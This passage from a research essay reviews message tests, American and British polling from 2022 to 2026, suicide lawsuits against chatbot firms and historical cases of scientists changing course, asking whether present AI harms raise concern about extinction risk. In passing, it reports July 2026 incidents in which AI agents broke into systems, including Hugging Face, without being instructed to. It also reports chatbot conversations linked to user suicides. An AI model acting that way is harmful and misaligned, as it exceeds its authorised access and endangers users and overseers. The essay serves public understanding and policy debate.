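The jobs theme ranked first, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Three messages are also not much to judge a theme by. The mental-health theme's negative score came entirely from one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

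The authors have an interest in the result, which supports the strategy they recommend. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. But they also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them personally, so they had some reason to hope that such warnings would do well.

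They suggest the warnings did badly because thoughts of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and people pay more attention to things that resemble their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of any of this for AI. The point about death relies on terror management theory, and Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) did not find the expected effect when they had many laboratories repeat one of that theory's classic experiments.

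The paper contains one faint sign that concern about present harms carries over to future risks. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news that a 16-year-old named Adam Raine had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, and searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the rise in "AI extinction" searches as incidental. It could mean that news of Raine's death led a few people to wonder about human extinction, but OpenAI also released a major new model that month, and search counts don't show who was searching or why.

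Their hope of reducing future risk rests mostly on policies that people could support without worrying about that risk. Anger about chatbots and children might lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also apply to more dangerous systems. They concede that it might equally lead only to age limits for chatbots.

A British trial from March 2026 improved on this by assigning people to messages at random. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

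Extinction ranked last in both countries, which makes that result more convincing. The order of the other themes was less stable. Jobs ranked first in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain, and the American test had no environmental message. The index also sets the top message at 100, so it doesn't show the absolute size of the differences. For example, if the environmental text had persuaded an extra 5 people in every 100 to act, a score of 14 could mean that the extinction text persuaded an extra 0.7. If the environmental text had persuaded an extra 50, the gap would matter far more.

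Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. This fits a dispute over a data centre, where residents can blame a particular company for their water and power bills. It may be less helpful for the grounding claim, because those residents want lower bills, and a data centre's electricity use is little evidence that its owners will lose control of an AI system. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes a better route from present harms to future risk. A parent who starts by worrying about AI companions may come to see that developers can't reliably make these systems safe, and then see what that implies for more powerful ones. The essay calls this a wager, and the trial did not test it.

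### Stating the extinction risk directly

Some people think that starting with smaller harms is a mistake. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argued that people who believe this, including those who work in policy, should say so plainly and often. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they find it easier to treat extinction as a serious problem when the speaker treats it as an obvious one than when the speaker seems embarrassed to mention it.

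On this view, a campaigner who talks about deepfakes while privately fearing extinction may do harm, because listeners will reasonably conclude that deepfakes are the main worry. They may also feel tricked when they learn what the campaigner really fears. Soares relied mainly on experience of such conversations, which is weak evidence because unconvinced people often just change the subject.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience at Harvard thought about AI risk before and after an event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares asked audience members for the probability that AI would cause human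 extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Another 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

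People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

| Had heard or read about the risk | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits the expectation that experts would hardly change their minds. Two of them lowered their estimates, but that is too few to show a trend.

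The audience was very unusual. These people had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and 93% already agreed with the global priority statement before Soares spoke, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll. Even the newcomers, who hadn't read much about the danger, were interested enough to come, so they may be much easier to persuade than newcomers who didn't attend. Forty people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the results exaggerate the change.

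The study also had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares asked for the second set of answers straight after the event. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped they would, although the survey was anonymous. It is unknown whether the change lasted a week. The two authors were also the event's speaker and moderator.

Other evidence for the direct approach is similarly patchy. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study of 100 people in which short explanations of AI risk raised concern and support for regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction in public but accepts that the extinction argument works on some politicians, since a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety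 measures publicly. Politicians who agree to such a meeting are a selected audience too, but they can change the law.

The randomised headlines are stronger evidence because Hoes and Gilardi did not select participants for an interest in extinction. Five headlines about it still raised participants' ratings of the danger. The effect was small, but the headlines took perhaps a minute to read. By contrast, the company heads' warnings in the Engagious script did not sway conservatives. Those executives are still building the systems they warn about, which may make even a blunt warning sound insincere.

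These results are compatible with extinction ranking last in the message tests. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message was most compelling, and Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, but neither asked whether a message changed how likely people thought a catastrophe was. A person can find a warning about extinction unpleasant, choose the message about children instead, and still come to believe that extinction is more likely than she had thought. She may then do nothing about it because she can't see what a petition would achieve.

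So a campaigner who wants signatures next month has good reason to start with harms close to people's own lives, while one who wants people to understand the larger danger has some reason to describe it openly. No one has yet tested whether starting with the closer harms eventually leads people to understand the larger danger. An experiment could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen groups the same argument about extinction after a story about a wrongful arrest, an account of the July intrusion, or nothing.

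## What moved public opinion on AI, 2022 to 2026

An experiment shows how one message affects a few thousand people within a few minutes. To find out whether real events changed what a whole country fears, pollsters have to ask similar people the same question before and after those events. Most AI surveys are run only once, as Our World in Data's *Data update* points out, and nearly all the repeated ones are American.

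Filling the gaps by joining different polls together can be badly misleading. In spring 2026, 45% of Americans told the polling firm YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI and human survival. On a single chart, that would look like a rise of 28 points in six months. But YouGov asked whether AI "will cause the end" of humanity, while Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to worry about. Also, 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Some of the 28-point difference may be a real change in opinion, but nobody can say how much.

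### Fear of extinction since 2023

YouGov's series is the most useful for the grounding claim because it measures concern about the future risk itself. Since April 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines its first two polls with later results from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *AI* (2026).

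| When people answered | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | About 1,100 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The smaller polls have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a difference of less than about 6 points between two of them could easily be chance. The ten-point fall between early 2023 and late 2024 is too big to be easily explained by chance, and the recovery since then is probably real too. Over the full three years, concern about extinction hardly changed.

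Concern fell while news of present harms was piling up, which is some evidence against a simple version of the grounding claim. In August 2023 Porcha Woodruff sued the city of Detroit over a false face match that had led police to arrest her when she was eight months pregnant. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that played a faked recording of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Concern might have fallen further without such stories.

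Warnings fit the early part of the series better. YouGov's first poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in some AI development. The poll's high result may partly reflect the publicity, which then faded. The order of the questions probably mattered little. People in the first poll read about the letter and its warning of "profound risks" just before the question on extinction, which could have raised the result. YouGov tested this in the second poll by moving the question about the pause to the end and letting people say that extinction through AI was impossible, and the result was the same.

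It is less clear what people mean by "concerned". The second poll asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). But 25% were also at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. 46% were concerned about extinction through AI, but only 43% had been concerned when YouGov asked about extinction in general, which includes extinction through AI. Naming a cause seems to worry people more. In a survey published in early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology", with no mention of AI, would end the human race. A good part of the 45% may therefore be a general unease about technology that an AI incident would do little to change.

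### The jump in 2023

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 37% said they were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share reached 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

The whole jump occurred between surveys in December 2022 and summer 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and for many people it was the first AI program they had knowingly talked to. The open letter followed in March 2023. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of these events harmed identifiable people.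 The largest shift in this series followed a striking new product and several warnings, and Pew's yearly surveys can't separate their effects.

Pew's question is also a poor measure of fear of extinction. In 2023, 61% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of those under 30. In YouGov's poll that April, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with only 30% of those aged 65 and over. If concern about AI in daily life spread to concern about extinction, we would expect the same people to have both.

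The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, has run a small series of surveys in the United States. Without first mentioning AI, it asks people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

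Each survey had about 300 people, so the rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be chance, though the rise from 12% to 15% could be. The Observatory recruits people through Prolific, whose users spend a lot of time online and may hear more about AI than most people. It calls its method rough, and some respondents gave contradictory answers. Someone who knows the argument about AI might also list three other dangers because they seem more likely. Still, the Observatory's figure rose or held steady between 2023 and 2024, while YouGov's fell. More people may have come to think of AI as a possible cause of extinction even as fewer said it worried them.

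Gallup's polls with Bentley University, like YouGov's, found that opinion of AI improved after 2023 and then worsened, though the two pollsters asked quite different questions. The share of Americans who say that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The rise from 2025 to 2026 was steepest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%.

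### Lawsuits over suicides

The lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots are the closest thing to a national test of whether present-day AI harms make the public take future risk seriously, because they had named victims, parents who spoke in public, and months of coverage. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.

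YouGov's lowest result for concern about extinction, 36%, comes from interviews that began about five weeks after Garcia sued. YouGov had last asked the question a year earlier, so concern might have been even lower just before the lawsuit, but it clearly did not rise sharply afterward.

The polls are better timed to show any effect of the Raine case, in which the family sued on 26 August 2025. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from 8–11 August, 45% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society. At the end of March 2026, after the Raine lawsuit and the seven that followed, the figure was 46%. Concern about extinction went from 43% in June 2025 to 45%, a change well within the margin of error. The share of people who chose "concerned" to describe their feelings about advances in AI was 47% in a YouGov survey of March 2025 and 47% a year later.

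These polls are months apart, so they would miss a short burst of alarm. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed a jump in Google searches for "AI regulation" in August 2025, which may reflect such a burst and shows that some people were at least curious about what the law could do. If that interest lasted no longer than concern about the climate does after a heatwave, it had ended by late December.

News of AI harms, even news as terrible as a chatbot harming a child, may also have left many people's views unchanged because they already expected AI to get out of hand. In a Reuters poll published the day before the Raines sued, 67% of Americans thought AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

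Even worsening mental health, the harm at the centre of the lawsuits, did not become one of the public's main worries about AI. When YouGov asked about fifteen possible effects of AI in spring 2026, mental health ranked thirteenth, with 43% very concerned. Deepfakes ranked first with 63%. The reinforcement of social biases, the harm that presentists have campaigned on for longest, ranked last with 37%. Only 18% were very concerned about extinction, far fewer than for any of the fifteen effects.

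The lawsuits did have practical results. In October 2025 California passed a law, supported by Garcia, requiring companies with companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Like the Detroit settlement over face matches, the law addressed a present harm, with no visible change in what the public feared from future AI.

### The incidents of July and the warnings of September

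In the summer of 2026, disclosures of AI incidents and warnings about future AI risk came close together. In July and early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed the intrusions by AI agents. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger AI might pose to humanity's existence, and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development so that regulation could catch up. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

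To separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the warnings, we need polls conducted in the weeks between them. Publication dates can be misleading about when people were interviewed. Pew published its figures on 18 August but conducted its interviews in June. Semafor reported Gallup's gloomier figures on 29 July, only eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the incidents are unlikely to explain them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published a survey on 10 August that had ended on 19 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

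The Annenberg survey is still a useful baseline because it questioned mostly the same people twice. In February and March, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026). In June and July, 39% did (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI W38 Topline*, 2026), so opinion was not getting steadily worse just before the incidents.

Two polls cover the weeks that matter most. YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026), conducted on 25–27 July, a few days after OpenAI came forward, found that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. About eight weeks earlier, three-quarters had thought AI incapable of making such decisions, according to *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026).

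The second is the August round of a monthly Reuters/Ipsos poll, which has asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share who said it was rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest so far, in the round that ended on 20 September, after the warnings. The table shows these results alongside Quinnipiac's and those of a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, which Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes.

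| Question | Before the incidents | Between incidents and warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot make ethical decisions, or people don't trust it to (Economist/YouGov) | About 75% | 73% | – |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | Below 39% | 36% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | Much the same in March | – | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast (two pollsters) | – | 63% (YouGov) | 64% (AP-NORC) |

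Neither the incidents nor the warnings produced anything like the ten-point swings that followed reactor accidents. The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll may be due to chance, which could produce a difference of nearly 4 points with about 1,300 people in each round.

But these questions are about AI's general effects, its ethics and its speed. An escape by AI agents should mostly affect fear of losing control, and no two polls measured that fear with the same wording just before and just after July. The September surveys give high figures but have no baseline. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) seems to report the same poll as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which has about two-thirds seeing at least a moderate risk. That is much milder than the headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority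 of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which covers a Politico poll from the same month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

YouGov did find concern about AI rising quickly among Americans in a poll from 18–21 September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). It also found worry rising in Britain after a week of warnings (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*). So the September warnings may well have raised fear of AI's risks in particular, while opinion of its everyday effects stayed about the same.

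The incidents alone probably did so little partly because most people had not heard of them. In the Engagious focus groups of mid-August, few participants knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. In September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but the difference is large. A call to slow down from the people who build AI is front-page news, while a break-in at a company that hosts datasets is a story for the technology pages.

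The warnings weren't necessarily the only cause of whatever changed in September. Journalists who covered them also retold the July incidents, as Reuters did in its report on the poll, so many people probably learned of both in the same week. The executives could also point to the incidents, whereas in 2023 they had no such examples. The September polls therefore measure the effect of warnings on a public that was just finding out about the incidents.

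In Quinnipiac's September poll, two months after AI agents had attacked a company without anyone telling them to, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. If the incidents had taught people to fear agents in particular, we might expect a larger share to choose agents. But there is no earlier figure, so 33% could be a large increase.

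### Jobs, habits and party

Several slower changes could explain as much as any single event. The most obvious is fear for jobs. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup found a smaller rise, from 73% to 79%, between 2025 and 2026, and Pew found a rise from 64% to 71% over the two years from 2024. In June 2026, half of Americans worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Someone who resents AI because of her daughter's job prospects may well sound more worried about everything else a pollster asks about AI. In Gallup's and Pew's surveys, young adults' views of AI soured as their fears about work rose sharply.

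Jobs do not fully explain the change in public opinion, though. Since 2023, YouGov has asked employed people whether they are concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI. The share who are concerned has hardly moved, from 35% in July 2023 and June 2025 to 36% in spring 2026. The share who thought AI would reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction began to climb again. In spring 2026, only 2% of Americans said they had lost work or pay to AI, and 74% knew of nobody who had. For most people, job losses from AI are therefore another future risk that they know about from warnings.

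The share of Americans who use AI at least daily also rose, from 11% in August 2025 to 18% in spring 2026. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction through AI, compared with 37% of people who never used it. If seven in every hundred people had gone from never using AI to using it often, and had adopted the views of other frequent users, that alone would have raised the national figure by 0.07 × 26, or almost 2 points, which is the whole rise between June 2025 and spring 2026. This calculation overstates the effect, since frequent users are also younger and young people were more concerned anyway, but it shows how concern could rise without any event causing it.

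In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that many people who worried about AI also used it regularly, asking about their health or budget. Using a capable system seems to make people like it more, but also makes it easier for them to imagine it doing something terrible.

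Concern about AI has also split along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A 19-point rise among liberals and none among conservatives is hard to explain by evidence that was available to everyone. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and many Americans take their view of an issue from their party's leaders, as they do with climate change.

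It is unclear when the shift happened, and the incidents could have contributed if liberals were more likely to hear about them. Many conservatives are concerned too. In late July, 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and conservatives in the Engagious focus groups were shaken when they heard about the break-in. But an incident that people hear about mainly through a political argument may worry only one side.

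### Concern without priority

By mid-2026, concern about AI had not made it a political priority. The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

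Few voters were in both groups. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. This means roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction included AI, compared with about 5% of all other voters. Because of rounding, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%, but believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to make a voter at most slightly more likely to treat AI as an important issue. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

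"Don't care" is a harsh description. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent has an urgent reason to make that one of them. Some people may have said "likely" without really meaning it. Others think they can do nothing about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the robots in *The Terminator*, but said he couldn't control where AI was heading.

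Climate change shows the same gap between concern and voting. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of YouGov's question on extinction, pointed out that over half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet votes for Europe's green parties had not risen sharply.

The Argument's staff expected that only something concrete would close the gap. Lakshya Jain, who runs its polling, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown for years that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but the issue hurt Republicans badly only after the court did so. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that AI would become a priority through a crisis. The abortion comparison suits job losses better than extinction, because women lost a right they had already used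 and could vote to get it back.

The 6% figure predates both the incidents and the warnings, so it would be the natural baseline for measuring how they affected the salience of AI. The large majorities in the autumn polls are no substitute for it. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers, and respondents didn't have to choose between AI and other issues, such as food prices.

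AI was a real issue in the campaign for the elections of 3 November, mainly because of data centres. By October these had become prominent in several major races, according to the Associated Press. Nearby residents object to the noise, among other things. Their objections are to a present, local nuisance, so a vote against a data centre is little evidence of what the voter thinks about losing control of AI. Neither party stood to gain much from that larger issue, since few Americans thought one would handle AI better than the other.

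### The dispute about warning shots

People who worry about extinction through AI have long disagreed about whether a warning shot would persuade the public and governments. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would do for AI what an alarm does for a fire. The essay begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

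Yudkowsky concluded that people often fail to react to signs of danger because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weak evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but when one sounds, everyone knows it is acceptable to leave the building. Yudkowsky thought AI would produce many warning signs, but that each would be open to dispute, so it would never become acceptable to panic.

The July incidents closely fit this description. Experts argued over whether "rogue" was the right word, and most of the public did not notice. The September warnings look more like an alarm, because when the head of an AI company asks for a slowdown, a politician or an engineer is less embarrassed to ask for one too.

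Many Americans seem to have been willing to support slowing AI development as early as 2023. In April of that year, a neutrally worded YouGov question found 57% in favour of a six-month pause on some AI development and 22% against. Support was 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders' letter, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. In September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% that it would be bad. A pause is more drastic than a slowdown, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that three more years of warnings and incidents won over many people. If embarrassment kept anyone from calling for a slowdown, it was more likely people inside companies and governments, whom these polls do not single out.

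Nate Soares made a different argument in his 2022 essay *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and some experts suspected the virus had come from a laboratory. Yet governments had not agreed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though these have few commercial uses. Since a disaster on that scale had not led to such a ban, Soares thought a smaller one was unlikely to lead to sensible policy on AI, which is worth far more money.

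So far the American government's response supports Soares. The president rejected a slowdown within weeks of the companies' calls for one, although 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The companies' calls fit the essay less well. Executives who stand to lose a great deal of money from slower development asked for it two months after a limited failure that hurt nobody. They may have had other reasons, including the abilities of models they had not yet released, and asking for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

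## When scientists in other fields changed course

Polls of the public can't test whether present-day AI harms make researchers take future AI risk seriously. Physicists, geneticists and virologists have all seen dangers in their own research, and some changed course. In each case it matters whether anyone had been hurt yet, who knew about it, what the researchers did differently, who made them do it, and whether the change lasted.

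These cases are famous because somebody acted, so they are a poor guide to how often a harm changes what scientists do, but they are more useful for learning whether scientists need to see a harm before they act.

### Physicists before and after Hiroshima

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago was part of the American project to build an atomic bomb. Many of its scientists worried about what the bomb would lead to, but secrecy and a heavy workload made this hard to discuss. By the spring of 1945 they had finished most of their work. On 1 June a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When the news reached Chicago, the physicist James Franck set up a group to study the question, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

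Within days, the group finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which recommended demonstrating the bomb before using it on a city. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race, and that other countries could have bombs within ten years. In the preamble, they wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They felt they had to speak anyway, because they knew of a danger that almost nobody else had heard of.

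When the Franck Report warned about atomic bombs in June 1945, none had yet exploded, even in a test, so it described a harm that people could only imagine. It compared that harm to one Americans remembered, asking readers to picture a Pearl Harbor a thousand times worse in every major city.

The government did not take their advice. Four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told it they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people.

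Within months, scientists from Chicago, Los Alamos and other sites had formed associations that merged into the Federation of American Scientists. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The associations fought a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic research, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. The associations also wanted international control of atomic weapons but did not get it.

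The bombing of Hiroshima only partly explains this movement. It gave the scientists an audience, but it also ended much of the secrecy that had kept them quiet, and the war was over a few days later. Rabinowitch and the physicist Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's group, had held much the same views in June. For them, the main difference after August was that they could speak in public.

Physicists changed their public statements more than their work. Hans Bethe, for example, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb and later worked on it. The United States went from about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 to over 18,000 in 1960. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' campaign may have backfired, because people who fear nuclear weapons can decide that their own country needs more of them.

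### A pause with no victims

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make *recombinant DNA* by joining DNA from different organisms. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes one of their fears, that disease-causing genes could turn the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* into a carrier of cancer. Since *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, it was easy to imagine how an accident might spread.

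Paul Berg of Stanford had planned an experiment of roughly this kind, using DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, and postponed it after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments until they had met to discuss them, and biologists widely complied.

The scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). They agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for those that might be more dangerous. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the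 National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funds.

Nobody was known to have been hurt, and the summary statement of the Asilomar Conference noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. But the worry had some basis in fact, because millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with the same monkey virus before 1963, though without any clear sign of harm.

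The biologists acted partly out of conscience and partly to protect themselves. On the evening before the final session, lawyers warned them that an injured person could sue them, and many of them feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they wrote none. The resulting rules still exist, although the NIH began to relax them a few years later, as the altered bacteria turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole effort had been unnecessary.

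Critics objected to what the meeting left out. The organisers had confined the agenda to safety, so the participants did not discuss biological weapons, who would control the new industry, or whether anyone should alter human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had been making public policy in private. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that treating the problem as one of containment helped scientists keep control of the decisions.

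The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days, but it excluded serious questions. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to make biological weapons with the same techniques. A discussion in California would hardly have stopped it, but the case shows that scientists can take great care over accidents while setting aside deliberate misuse. That is a problem for Baum's hope that a habit of caring about some effects of research will extend to other effects.

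### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a rare liver disease that he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of a gene. He died four days later. The treatment, rather than his illness, seems to have killed him, according to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects*.

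American rules already required researchers at institutions with NIH money to report every serious problem in a gene-therapy trial to the NIH immediately. After Gelsinger's death, researchers sent in many late reports. California Healthline's *Reports Disclose 691 Deaths and Illnesses* counts 691 serious events, 652 of them new to the NIH. *Washington Post* reporters made the figures public after a freedom-of-information request, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger’s Death?*. Before that, some researchers had reported a death and two serious illnesses to the NIH but insisted that it keep the reports confidential.

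Many volunteers in gene therapy trials were already very ill, so the 691 events do not represent 691 people harmed by the therapy. Some researchers had also told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and assumed that was enough. Even so, the figures count against the idea that researchers will change their behavior once they know about a harm. The people running these trials knew more about the deaths and illnesses than anyone else, yet for years most did not send in the required reports, until a death became a public scandal and the authorities started asking.

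The authorities also forced most of the changes that followed. In January 2000 the FDA suspended human research at the university's gene-therapy institute, and the university eventually closed the programme, according to Distillations, a history-of-science magazine. James Wilson, who had led the research, agreed in 2005 to five years of restrictions on his work with human subjects. The FDA and the NIH both monitored trials more closely. Seachrist reported at the time that some members of the NIH's own advisory committee resisted new reporting standards proposed by a working group.

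The stricter approach partly lasted. In 2001 the NIH narrowed its rule so that researchers had to report quickly only events that were unexpected and possibly linked to the treatment. In 2019 it ended its separate review of gene-therapy trials, saying the FDA already did the job. The death also made people sceptical of gene therapy, which stalled the field for years, according to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025).

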